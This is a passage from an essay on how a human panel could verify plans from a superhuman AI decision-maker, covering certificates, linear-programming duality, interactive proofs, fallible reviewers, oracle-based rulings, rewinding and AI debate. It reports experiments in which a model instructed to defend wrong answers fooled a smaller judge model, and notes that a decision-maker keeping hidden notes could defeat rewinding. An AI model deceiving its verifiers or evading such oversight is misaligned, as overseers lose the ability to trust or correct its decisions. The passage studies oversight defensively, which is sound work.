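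This is a reason to require the decision-maker to supply the certificate, and to let the decision lapse if it can't. The rule protects soundness, but it may exclude better decisions. That exclusion rarely matters when choosing a program that must halt, because many programs obviously halt and usually one of them will do the job. But the best hospital plan might be one whose merits nobody can demonstrate briefly. A panel that kept rejecting plans without a certificate would then get a plan that is easier to defend but treats fewer people.

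Wentworth was also unconvinced, because he thinks the real problem is an adversary. Someone who wants a bad plan to pass will look for one that seems obviously fine to the reviewer, so the reviewer never thinks to send it back. Christiano answered that somebody else could then point out the mistake. It is very hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but fairly easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one, if necessary by exploiting it. He asked for an example of a hole that is really hard to confirm once somebody has claimed it exists.

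Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples was very weak evidence, because nobody would have noticed flaws that people couldn't recognise even after an explanation. He also cited juries, whose unreliability suggests to him that ordinary people often can't tell which lawyer has the better argument. Another commenter objected that juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as unclear instructions or jurors choosing to ignore them. Christiano thought that researchers could still make progress by looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, or by studying fields where the truth eventually comes out. He had looked at some results from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

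Christiano seems to me to have the stronger argument about appeals, but only up to a point. An appeal starts with a particular complaint, so the panel has to check one alleged fault rather than search the whole plan. Appeals can also work without catching every fault. Christiano observes that a meaningful chance of being caught can deter fraud, and the threat of an appeal can influence a decision-maker in the same way. But the woman waiting for her hip operation is unlikely to spot a subtle flaw in a superhuman plan, so she would need a capable ally, perhaps another AI system. And if the panel needs to know that a plan has no flaws at all, confirming one fault after another won't be enough, because the panel won't know whether others remain.

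### The things nobody thinks to check

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* illustrates the disagreement with household objects. He thinks that if he picked one at random, such as his fridge, keyboard or water bottle, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws because buyers don't notice them. He expects the same problem with work that people delegate to AI systems, because people will check only the properties they know how to check, and these will not include all the ones that matter.

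One commenter, by contrast, wrote that learning more about popular products mostly reveals clever features he hadn't appreciated, and that a buyer with little time can be better off with an imperfect product. Wentworth accepts that his claim is testable, but says that testing it would take a lot of work because somebody would have to research many products. Without that research, it is hard to know how common the hidden faults he describes are.

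Another comment under the same post sharpens the objection. Suppose you want the fridge that is best for you according to your own long-term values. You can't write a test that only the best fridge would pass. Even if an AI system gave you a proof, you couldn't tell whether it made the right assumptions about your values. Someone replied that choosing a fridge isn't the sort of problem complexity theorists mean when they call a problem hard. You can usually describe a method that would solve a hard mathematical problem given unlimited time, such as trying every possibility, but you can't describe any method for choosing the fridge.

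The reply is correct, but I don't think it helps people who argue that checking is easy. It means that a decision can be hard to check for two unrelated reasons: the check may take too long, as with a huge set of possible plans, or there may be no specification to check against, as with the fridge. Better mathematics or faster machines could help with a slow check, but they wouldn't provide a missing specification.

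### What exactly is the decision-maker claiming?

When there is a specification, the difficulty of checking a plan depends on what the decision-maker claims about it. The easiest claim to check is that the plan meets the conditions. The plan is often its own certificate, because the panel can check it against each condition in turn. The nine absolute rules of the hospital contest can be checked this way, and so can the 300 mutual friends.

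The claim that no better plan exists is usually much harder to check, because it is a claim about every alternative. A list of 300 names proves that a group of 300 mutual friends exists, but nobody knows a short certificate that would prove, in general, that there is no group of 301. Most complexity theorists doubt that one exists. They put such questions in *co-NP*, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. Here, a single group of 301 would be enough to refute the claim. The claim that a plan contains no hidden harm has the same form. As a commenter on Wentworth's earlier post put it, you can show me a plan that contains no secret message, but seeing the plan doesn't make it easy for me to verify that.

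This lopsidedness lets an appellant win by producing a better plan, since the panel can use the validator to compare the two plans in seconds. One researcher improved five published hospital plans by rearranging the nurses. But finding a better plan than a superhuman planner's takes an ability close to the planner's, so the appellant could not do it unaided.

A claim that every objection has an answer is harder still to check. Suppose the decision-maker promises that the hospital can cope if any five of its 45 nurses fall ill. There are 1,221,759 ways to choose the five, and each needs a replacement roster that works. Any one roster is easy to check, but the full set would be far too long for a panel to read. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) shows a similar general result for methods that translate one problem into another. Checking that a method is correct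 on every input is a level harder than checking individual cases. The same goes for a panel that wants assurance about a decision-maker's whole policy rather than one patient's treatment.

These rankings describe the worst case, and a particular claim may be easier than its type suggests. If the hospital needs only 40 nurses and each of the 45 can do every job, one sentence answers all 1,221,759 objections. Prime factors are another exception. Nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to find the factors of a very large number, and online encryption depends on this. But a complete list of prime factors settles negative claims as well as positive ones. For example, 8,633 is 89 times 97, and both are prime, so it has no factor between 2 and 88. Ideally, every government decision would be this easy to confirm in both directions, however hard it was to reach.

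### Proving that no plan does better

Some planning problems come close. Suppose the decision-maker is building clinics for a region. A type A clinic serves 3,000 patients and a type B clinic serves 2,000. If it builds *x* clinics of type A and *y* of type B, it must keep within three limits:

- The budget pays for four clinics, so *x* + *y* ≤ 4.
- A type A clinic needs one specialist and a type B clinic needs three, and there are six specialists, so *x* + 3*y* ≤ 6.
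- Only three sites suit a type A clinic, so *x* ≤ 3.

The decision-maker announces three clinics of type A and one of type B, which will serve 11,000 patients. The panel can easily confirm that the plan meets the conditions, since it uses four units of budget, six specialists and three sites. But a town that wanted a second type B clinic appeals, saying that a better plan must exist.

The panel could answer by trying all nine combinations of whole clinics that the limits allow. For a country with thousands of clinics this would be hopeless, but a shorter argument works at any size. Double the budget limit to get 2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 8. Then add the site limit, *x* ≤ 3. The result is

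3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11.

The left side is the number of patients served, in thousands, so no plan within the limits can serve more than 11,000, including plans nobody has thought of. The certificate is the set of multipliers 2, 0 and 1 for the budget, specialist and site limits. Anyone who can add can check it without knowing how the decision-maker found the plan or the multipliers.

Bad multipliers cannot lead the panel to accept a false bound. You can multiply each limit by any nonnegative number and add up the results. If the total has at least 3 in front of *x* and at least 2 in front of *y*, the right side is a true upper bound on the number of patients, because the number of clinics can't be negative. Tripling the budget limit, for example, gives 3*x* + 3*y* ≤ 12, which correctly shows that no plan serves more than 12,000, though this bound is weaker than the other one. In proof-system terms,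 the check is sound even if the decision-maker is lying.

Finding the lowest bound is itself a planning problem, with the multipliers as the unknowns. Let *u*, *v* and *w* be the multipliers of the budget, specialist and site limits. The task is to make 4*u* + 6*v* + 3*w* as small as possible while keeping *u* + *v* + *w* ≥ 3 and *u* + 3*v* ≥ 2. This is called the *dual* of the original problem. Both problems are *linear programs*, which means that the goal and every limit are weighted sums and the quantities may be fractions. By the strong duality theorem, if a linear program has a best plan, the lowest bound from its dual equals the value of that plan. So a proof that nothing beats the best plan always exists, and it needs only one number for each limit.

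The programs mentioned earlier that return a certificate with each answer can use this directly. The solver returns the plan and the multipliers, and a separate checker does the sums. An honest solver with the best plan can always pass, a property called completeness. The same sums can show that a request is impossible. If the town demands a plan that serves 12,000 people, the panel can show in two lines that the limits rule it out.

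Certificates like this can also show which changes would not help. The clinic problem has a second one. Two thirds of the specialist limit gives ⅔*x* + 2*y* ≤ 4, and seven thirds of the site limit gives 7⁄3*x* ≤ 7. Together they give 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11 again, without using the budget limit, so more money alone would not let the region serve any more patients. With one more unit of budget and three more specialists, the region could build a second type B clinic and serve 13,000. A town that lost its appeal would then know what to ask for next.

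Short impossibility proofs exist for some other problems too. Suppose each patient needs her own room and can use only certain rooms. In 1935 the mathematician Philip Hall proved that if no assignment gives everyone a suitable room, some group of patients must have fewer suitable rooms between them than there are patients in the group. To justify leaving someone out, the decision-maker could point to six patients who all need one of the same five rooms, which most people would find convincing without any mathematics.

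### Why whole clinics spoil the proof

Now suppose one specialist retires, so that *x* + 3*y* ≤ 5. The old plan is no longer possible. If fractions of clinics were allowed, the best plan would be three clinics of type A and two thirds of a clinic of type B, which would serve 10,333 patients. Since clinics must be whole, the best real plan is three clinics of type A and none of type B, which serves 9,000.

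The multipliers can't prove that 9,000 is the maximum. Any bound they give also applies to fractional clinics, and the fractional plan meets all the limits and serves 10,333 patients, so no bound can be lower than that. Since whole clinics serve whole thousands, the panel can round the bound down to 10,000, but that is still 1,000 too high. To close the gap, the decision-maker has to split the problem into cases. If there is no type B clinic, the region can have at most three type A clinics, which serve 9,000. If there is at least one type B clinic, it takes three of the five specialists, leaving two for type A clinics, so the region serves at most 8,000.

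Two cases are easy to check, but hospital scheduling involves many all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to admit a patient, which day to operate, and which room to use. Each yes-or-no choice may double the number of cases, so with 500 choices the number of cases could in principle have 151 digits. Good solvers usually avoid almost all of these cases, because a bound from the multipliers often rules out many at once. The remaining proof can still have millions of steps, which a machine might check but a panel could not. In the worst case, nobody knows how to avoid an explosion in the length of the proof, and if NP and co-NP differ, as most theorists believe, it is unavoidable.

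The decision-maker can still give a weaker guarantee, that no plan is better than its own by more than a certain amount. In the clinic example, it could prove with a few multiplications that its 9,000 is within 1,000 of the best possible. The lower bounds on the hospital contest's penalty scores provide the same kind of guarantee, and they left gaps of 0.8 to 30 per cent. A certified gap of 0.8 per cent would probably satisfy most panels, but at 30 per cent the woman with the bad hip could reasonably say that nobody has shown there was no room for her.

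### What the sum leaves out

Even a perfect proof takes the figures as given. If the ministry has overestimated the number of patients a type B clinic can serve, checking the arithmetic will not reveal it. But the panel can find out which mistakes would change the decision. With the original six specialists, three clinics of type A and one of type B remain the best plan whether a type B clinic serves 1,000 patients or 8,000, although the total changes. The figure would have to exceed 9,000 before it was better to build two clinics of type B and none of type A. The town therefore gains nothing by proving that the ministry was off by a few thousand, but if it can prove that there are only five specialists, the plan no longer works.

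The town might instead object to the aim of maximising the number of patients, which counts every patient equally. Suppose the type B clinics are for remote valleys whose residents have no other doctor within two hours. If the ministry counted each of those patients as five, a type B clinic would be worth 10 instead of 2. The announced plan would then score 19, while two clinics of type B and none of type A would score 20. Multiplying the specialist limit by ten thirds proves that no plan scores higher than 20.

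The two plans are incompatible, yet each has a valid certificate that it is the best. The panel can check both certificates in a few minutes, but that won't help it decide whether a patient in the valleys should count once or five times.

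## Interactive proofs: testing one decision-maker by questions

For some true claims, such as that no plan beats the published one, nobody knows a general way to write a short certificate. But the panel can also question the decision-maker, and a liar who can't predict the questions will find it hard to prepare answers.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formalized this idea in 1985. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing time exchanges messages with a prover that it doesn't trust and whose computing power may be unlimited. The verifier chooses its questions partly at random, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim.

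Suppose a colour-blind official has two folders that look identical to him, and the decision-maker claims that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the decision-maker can answer correctly every time. If they don't, it can only guess, and the probability of guessing right ten times in a row is 1/1024, so ten correct answers can convince the official of a difference he cannot see.

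A transcript of the ten answers would not convince anyone else, because the official and the decision-maker could have agreed on the coin tosses beforehand. An appellant would therefore have to trust that the official's tosses were random or repeat the test with her own.

### Checking a table with coin tosses

Random questions can also check arithmetic. Suppose a hip operation takes one surgeon hour and three nurse hours, and a heart operation takes two surgeon hours and four nurse hours. North hospital will do five hip and seven heart operations, and South will do six and eight. The correct totals are:

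| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon hours | 19 | 22 |
| Nurse hours | 43 | 50 |

Mathematicians call this a *matrix product*, because it combines one table of numbers (hours per operation) with another (operations per hospital). Suppose the decision-maker wrongly claims that South needs 51 nurse hours. The panel could redo the whole table, but a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 is quicker. The panel tosses a coin for each hospital to decide whether to include it, then treats the included hospitals as a single hospital.

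If the coins select both hospitals, the merged hospital does 11 hip and 15 heart operations, which take 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93 nurse hours. The claimed figures add up to 43 + 51 = 94, so the panel catches the error. If the coins select only South, the panel calculates 50 hours, not the claimed 51, and catches the error again. If they select only North, or neither, the false table passes, so it passes one test with probability 1/2.

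A cleverer liar can't improve these odds. Suppose it claims 44 nurse hours for North and 49 for South, so that the errors cancel when the coins pick both hospitals. The lie is still exposed when the coins pick only one of them. In general, suppose the coin for any hospital with a wrong figure is tossed last. Including that hospital changes the gap between the claimed and true totals by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero both with and without it. At least one result of the last toss therefore exposes the lie, whatever the other coins did. A false table passes one test with probability at most 1/2, and ten tests with probability at most 1/1024.

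For two hospitals the test saves no work. But with 1,000 hospitals, 1,000 kinds of operation and 1,000 kinds of staff, redoing the table by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, while one test takes a few million steps. The decision-maker must publish its table before anyone tosses the coins, because otherwise it could choose errors that those tests miss.

### When spot checks work

Freivalds' test is powerful because at least half of the possible tests catch even a single wrong figure, however big the table is. Most rules don't have this property. Suppose a hospital plan must meet 200 requirements, and the panel checks them one at a time, picking at random from the full list, so it may pick the same one twice. If the plan violates one requirement, each check misses the violation with probability 199/200, and *n* checks all miss it with probability (199/200)ⁿ, which first falls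 below 5 per cent at 598 checks. Checking the whole list in order would take 200 checks and miss nothing. Even if the panel avoided repeats, it would need 191 checks to bring the probability below 5 per cent.

If the plan violates 20 requirements, each random check has a 90 per cent chance of missing them, and after 29 checks the chance of having found none is below 5 per cent. Random checks are therefore likely to expose a plan with many violations but can easily miss a single one. This weakness matters less in an appeal, where the panel can check the disputed requirement directly.

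These figures assume a reviewer who never makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly fails 2 per cent of sound items, and the panel rejects a plan after a single failure. A flawless plan then passes 29 checks with probability 0.98²⁹, or about 56 per cent. If she also misses half the violations she checks, she needs 59 checks to catch the plan with 20 violations as reliably as before, and a flawless plan passes only about 30 per cent of the time.

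A second reviewer could recheck every item the first reviewer fails. If he also wrongly fails 2 per cent of sound items, and his mistakes are independent of hers, they will both fail a given sound item only once in 2,500 times. A flawless plan then passes 29 checks almost 99 per cent of the time. But their mistakes may well not be independent, because an entry that confuses one reviewer may confuse the other.

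### A theory of fallible checkers

The usual theory of interactive proofs assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly. Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes by describing each check with two numbers. The number *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the verifier does the check correctly, and *c* is the lowest probability that the verifier does it correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the verifier makes a mistake, so its probability of passing is at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

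The reviewer starts with a score of 1. Each time the claim passes a check, she divides the score by the probability that a false claim would have passed. She rejects the claim if it fails any check, and accepts it when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she will take of accepting a false claim. If a false claim violates 20 of 200 requirements, a reviewer who makes no mistakes divides by 0.9 after each pass. With δ at 5 per cent, she needs a score of 20 and reaches it at the 29th check.

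This rule keeps the risk of accepting a false claim at or below δ, even when the prover adapts its answers. Zhang and colleagues prove a second guarantee, for true claims. Let *a* be the lowest probability that an honest AI system answers a question adequately. If *a* and *c* are the same in every round and the reviewer needs *K* passes, she accepts a true claim with probability at least (*ac*)ᴷ. With *a* = 1, *c* = 0.98 and *K* = 29, this lower bound is again 56 per cent.

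They call a review *certified* if the known values of these numbers guarantee that the risk of accepting a false claim and the risk of rejecting a true one both stay below chosen limits. Extra checks reduce the first risk and increase the second, so a review can be too short or too long, and sometimes no length keeps both risks within their limits. In one of their examples, a timetable has 100 requirements and the reviewer does each check correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. She would need 332 passes in a row to get the first risk down to 5 per cent, and the guaranteed chance that a sound timetable passes all 332 checks is close to zero.

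A reviewer will also want to follow up answers that look odd. The guarantee still holds if she keeps a fixed share of her checks for random picks from the full list and the prover can't tell which questions are random. Only the random picks count toward the guarantee, so if they make up a fifth of her checks, she needs 1,663 passes instead of 332.

Splitting a check into smaller ones can reduce the risk of accepting a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check a product of 20-by-20 tables. Multiplying the tables directly is exact but tiring, and they assume that the person gets it right 93.8 per cent of the time. The risk of accepting a false product is then up to 6.2 per cent, above their limit of 5. Five rounds of Freivalds' test take less arithmetic and reduce that risk to 3.3 per cent, while a true product still passes at least 91 per cent of the time. These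 results depend on assumed human error rates, and direct multiplication would also meet their limits on both kinds of error if it were half as taxing as they suppose.

Under certification, each bad plan has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. That doesn't mean a plan that passes is 95 per cent likely to be sound. If nearly all the plans were bad, most of those that passed could be bad too.

*c* is the hardest number to establish because it must hold in every round and against every prover, including one that gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. Zhang and colleagues note that an average success rate among test subjects would not be evidence for it. This is a serious problem with a superhuman decision-maker, which may be as good at confusing reviewers as it is at planning.

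They also did not measure *c*, because their simulations used no humans. One language model defended an answer and another challenged it. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions, it fooled the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 12 of 198 cases. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, it fooled Haiku in 18 of 198. On a harder set of questions, with no instruction to deceive, Haiku accepted 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25 per cent of its right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when it challenged GPT-5.5 on the same questions, accepting 37 per cent of wrong first answers and 73 per cent of right ones.

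The challengers in these simulations made up their own questions and followed no scoring rule, so the simulations don't test the two guarantees. The results do suggest that a free conversation is a poor substitute for checks with a known failure rate.

### Proving that there is no better plan

Interactive proofs can establish claims that have no known short certificate. *IP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which an interactive proof can convince a polynomial-time verifier that the answer is yes. *PSPACE* is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP, so it includes the question of whether any plan beats the published one. In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. So if a computer could settle a question with a reasonable amount of memory, even over billions of years, a powerful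 enough prover could convince a verifier of the answer in a reasonable amount of time.

The main technique turns a claim into a sum. Suppose the hospital can admit Ann, Ben or neither, but not both. Let *x* be 1 if it admits Ann and 0 if not, and define *y* the same way for Ben. The formula 1 − *xy* equals 1 for a permitted plan and 0 for a forbidden one, so its sum over all four combinations is the number of permitted plans, 3. The decision-maker falsely claims that it is 2.

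1. The panel asks for the total as a straight-line formula in *x*, already summed over Ben's two possibilities. The true formula is 2 − *x*. Its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 3, so the liar has to send another formula, such as 2 − 2*x*, whose values add up to 2.
2. The panel picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 7, and puts it in place of *x*. The liar's formula gives −12, so the liar must now defend −12 as the total for *x* = 7. The true total is −5.
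3. The panel asks for a straight-line formula in *y* for *x* = 7. The true one is 1 − 7*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −5. The liar needs −12, so it sends 1 − 14*y*.
4. The panel picks another random number, say 3, for *y*. The liar's formula gives −41. The panel puts *x* = 7 and *y* = 3 into the original formula, 1 − *xy*, gets −20, and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each random number gives the liar at most a 1 in 101 chance of ending up with a true claim to defend. The liar's overall chance of succeeding is less than 2 per cent.

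The panel could have counted the plans in this example, but nobody could list all the plans for 500 yes-or-no choices. Questioning the decision-maker would still take only 500 rounds, one for each choice. To show that no plan beats its own, the decision-maker would prove that the number of permitted plans with a lower penalty is zero. Realistic rules produce curves rather than straight lines, so the panel would need a wider range of random numbers and a simple program to do the sums.

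The theorem is less useful to the woman waiting for a hip operation than it looks, because it limits the verifier's work but not the prover's. The decision-maker needs the totals to answer honestly, and the general method may require it to add up more plans than any computer could. A system that finds excellent plans may therefore be unable to prove that they are the best.

Later researchers developed *doubly efficient* proofs, in which the honest prover also finishes in polynomial time. They suit a decision-maker that has done a long but feasible calculation and needs to prove the result. Noga Amit, Goldwasser and two colleagues have proposed training AI models to give such proofs. These *self-proving models* answer a question and then convince a fixed verifier that the answer is right. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the verifier is sound against every prover, but the model's ability to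 convince it holds only on average over a range of questions. The verifier would therefore rarely accept a wrong answer, but it might sometimes reject a right one because the model failed to prove it.

### Questions only a person can answer

Many decisions depend at some point on a human judgement, such as whether a patient is fit for surgery. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long legal contract that an AI system has drafted. A human expert's judgement determines whether each passage is right, but having the expert read the whole contract would cost too much. They treat the expert as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can see. The web or any other outside database can also be an oracle.

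Shamir's method fails with oracles. In its last step, the panel put *x* = 7 and *y* = 3 into the formula, although nobody can admit Ann seven times. This works because a formula has a value for any number. But if the rule is that Ann and Ben can both come in if a doctor approves, the doctor can judge only the four real combinations of admitting or refusing Ann and Ben, not *x* = 7 and *y* = 3.

A result *relativises* if it still holds when both sides can consult any oracle, and IP = PSPACE does not relativise. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute thinks results on interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Adding a second AI system to argue the opposing case gives a version that relativises, though it relies on one of the two systems being truthful.

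No general solution exists for a single prover. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no method can provide short, easily checked proofs for every calculation that consults an oracle giving random answers. This holds even if the verifier can ask questions and only needs protection against provers with limited computing power.

Chen and colleagues give the intuition. Suppose a ruling depends on 1,000 expert judgements and would change if any one of them did. The decision-maker can report 999 of them faithfully and lie about the other. A panel that asks the experts 30 of the questions again has a 3 per cent chance of catching the lie, and the other 970 answers may give no hint of where it is.

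### Rulings that survive a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues get round this result by restricting the kind of calculation. They call a calculation *robust* to degree ε if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a ruling rests on 200 expert judgements and is robust to changes in 10 per cent of them. To pass off a false ruling, a decision-maker must misreport more than 20 judgements, and the panel can catch it with 29 random checks, as with the plan that had 20 violations. If the ruling rested on two million judgements, 29 checks would still be enough.

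The simplest of their procedures has three steps.

1. The decision-maker lists every question it put to the experts, with the answers, and gives the panel a *hash* of the list. This is a short fingerprint, and finding a second list with the same fingerprint should be practically impossible, so the decision-maker can't change the list later.
2. It proves by established methods that the published rules, applied to the answers on the list, lead to the ruling. This step consults no experts, so the trouble with oracles doesn't arise.
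3. The panel picks entries at random, has the decision-maker reveal them, and puts the same questions to the experts.

If the ruling is false, either the proof in the second step fails or more than a fraction ε of the answers are false. In the latter case, a panel that checks 2/ε random entries has a less than 14 per cent chance of seeing only true answers, and checking more entries reduces that chance further.

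The first step is a weak point, because a superhuman decision-maker might break the hash. Chen and colleagues also describe versions that are sound against unlimited computing power, but these require more work from the panel.

They also have a procedure for rulings that aren't robust, which works if the oracle's answers follow a formula of low degree. It needs only one question to the oracle. Two different curves of low degree meet at only a few points, so if a decision-maker misreports even one answer, its curve will be wrong almost everywhere, and checking a random point will almost certainly reveal the error. Any database can be rewritten as such a formula, so the procedure could suit decisions that depend on official registers, if someone trustworthy did the rewriting. It doesn't work for the doctor, because a random point on the curve doesn't correspond to a patient the doctor could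 judge.

All these procedures treat the experts' answers as correct by definition, so they can show that the decision-maker reported the doctors' answers faithfully, but not that those answers were right. They also require a written description of the calculation, and Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody can describe the task. A superhuman decision-maker may well reach its plans by a method that nobody has written down. But the panel doesn't have to verify that method if it has published rules to test the plan against.

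### Making the decision-maker forget

In October 2026, Kalai, Xi and two other researchers returned to robust calculations in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026). Their procedure uses the fact that whoever runs an AI system can save its state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The system answers the second question without any memory of the first, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit its first, much as suspects questioned in separate rooms cannot match their stories.

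In this procedure, the decision-maker works out its full list of answers and the long accompanying proof, but doesn't send them. To read each entry, the panel restores the system to its state just after settling the list and asks for that entry alone. The reply can't depend on the panel's other questions, so it is as if the decision-maker had written the whole list down in advance.

This makes the hash unnecessary, and the guarantee holds even against unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues say it is unclear whether it is prudent to rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions when AI is bringing them under closer scrutiny. They cite the AI results against the exponential time hypothesis, which they say are still under review, and a theoretical attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that assumes those results.

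The guarantee fails if the decision-maker can keep notes anywhere the panel doesn't rewind, such as on another computer. A company could probably prevent this while testing its own model, but doing so would be much harder for a system that governs a country and is connected to every hospital. The panel might question an isolated copy instead. The copy wouldn't have to be faithful, because a proof that the ruling is correct is equally good whoever supplies it.

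Guan and colleagues tested the procedure with an image classifier as the oracle. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels and is right 59 per cent of the time. The calculation determined whether the classifier guessed a particular digit from most of a set of up to 67 million random six-pixel views. The verifier typically consulted the classifier 74 to 80 times, however many views there were, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. For the largest calculations, the prover took about 60 times as long as it would take to compute the majority directly.

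The researchers had selected images for which the majority was clear. They also acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. The procedure is useful only when the rules do something more complicated with the answers than take a majority, which the researchers have not yet tried.

### When a ruling turns on one fact

Many appeals concern decisions that aren't robust. The air traffic controllers in *Banks* lost their jobs over a single laboratory's results. The woman's hip operation fits into her surgeon's Monday if it takes 90 minutes, but not if it takes 120. Random checks are unlikely to find a mistake in that one figure. The plan as a whole can still be robust, in the sense that no single patient's record affects its total penalty much. The panel could then correctly confirm that the plan is close to the best possible,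 even though a clerical error has left her out of it.

A ruling that depends on one fact is easy to check if the panel knows which fact it is. Suppose the law grants a benefit only to people who meet all of 1,000 conditions. To justify a refusal, the decision-maker only has to name one condition that the applicant doesn't meet, which she can dispute and the panel can check. Approvals are harder to check, because one false answer among the 1,000 can let in someone who doesn't qualify. Since people mostly appeal against refusals, the easier check is often the one they need. But when places are scarce, a refused applicant may have lost hers because the decision-maker wrongly approved somebody else.

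Chen and colleagues suggest making rulings robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. If five doctors each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of one another, the majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. The result is more robust when the margin is wider, since three answers would have to change to reverse a unanimous vote, but only one to reverse a three-to-two vote.

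The benefit also shrinks when a ruling depends on several such votes. If it requires a yes on ten points, and all five doctors say yes to each, changing three of the 50 answers can reverse it, provided all three concern the same point. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of three false answers, the panel would have to check 31 of the 50. If all five doctors work from a record with the wrong operation time, they will probably all make the same mistake.

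## Debate: two AI systems before a human judge

A panel that rechecks entries at random will usually miss a single false entry, but someone who knows where it is can point to it. The woman waiting for a hip operation doesn't know enough about the plan to do that, but another AI system might. In a *debate*, two AI systems defend opposing answers before a weaker judge, and each can win by exposing the other's mistakes.

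In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems for tasks that people can't judge directly. Two systems see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which system gave the most useful true information. One system's gain is the other's loss. The hope is that training the systems to win will make their opening answers reliable enough to use without a debate. In an appeal, the panel would instead hold a debate about a particular decision that had already gone against somebody.

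"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob advise a traveller. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska wasn't the best answer. The debate follows one line of argument, so nobody has to list the merits of every destination. If both debaters are skilled, the traveller can learn something about all the other lines of argument from the one they choose.

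The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that experiments will have to show where this holds.

### Halving a ledger

Suppose the decision-maker refuses the woman on the grounds that the hospital has overspent its budget of £5,125,000 for the period. The ledger has 1,024 entries, and the decision-maker puts their total at £5,130,000. An AI system arguing for her, the *challenger*, puts it at £5,118,000. To settle this without help, the panel would have to check all 1,024 entries against their invoices and add them up.

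In a debate, each system also has to give a total for the first 512 entries and one for the last 512. Both give £2,559,000 for the first half. For the second half, the decision-maker gives £2,571,000 and the challenger gives £2,559,000. Each system's two figures have to add up to the total it has already given, so systems that disagree about the whole must disagree about at least one half. The panel ignores the first half and asks both systems for totals for the first and last 256 entries of the second half.

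Each round halves the number of entries in dispute, so after ten rounds only one is left. The decision-maker says that entry 613 is £13,200 and the challenger says it is £1,200. The panel looks at the invoice. In total, it has done 20 small sums and checked one document. A ledger with a million entries would have needed only ten more rounds. Spreading the lie over many entries wouldn't help the decision-maker, because the debate can end at any of the false ones.

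Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit. Nobody could list them all, but two systems that disagree about the count can keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether that number is prime.

A debate would also need only ten rounds to reach the single lie among 1,000 expert judgements, whereas 30 random checks would nearly always miss it. Unlike Shamir's method for a single prover, the debate would end with a question that an expert can answer.

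The challenger has to know which half is wrong. With a ledger this is easy, because any computer can add up the entries.

### What debate can settle in theory

A judge with polynomial time can settle the questions in NP by checking one system's solution. If a second system can then object, the judge can also settle claims that a solution survives every objection, and each further round allows a reply to the previous round.

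The hospital's claim that it can cope if any five nurses fall ill is one example. A written proof would need 1,221,759 rosters. In a debate, the challenger names five nurses and the decision-maker produces one roster that works without them. If the challenger can always find the five who are hardest to replace, that roster is enough to prove the claim.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, a result they write as DEBATE = PSPACE. An interactive proof with a single prover reaches the same class, but the single-prover result fails when the computation has to consult an oracle.

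The judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that for anything debate can settle, the number of bits (yes-or-no symbols) the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the question. Suppose one system writes down the result of every step in a calculation of about a million steps, and the other points to a step it says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step is disputed, one for its result and two for the values that went into it, for a total of 23. The proof doesn't show how hard the disputed step is to judge.

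These results rest on strong assumptions. Both systems must play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. They must be equally able, so that neither can make an argument that the other is too weak to answer. At least one must be honest, because if both lie, the judge learns only which one is better at lying. The judge must also decide the last step correctly.

Irving and colleagues had doubts about that last assumption. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a judge who starts with a false belief may keep it whatever the honest system says. The last step may also involve terms the judge doesn't know, as it would in a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and finding out which questions people can't judge at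 all.

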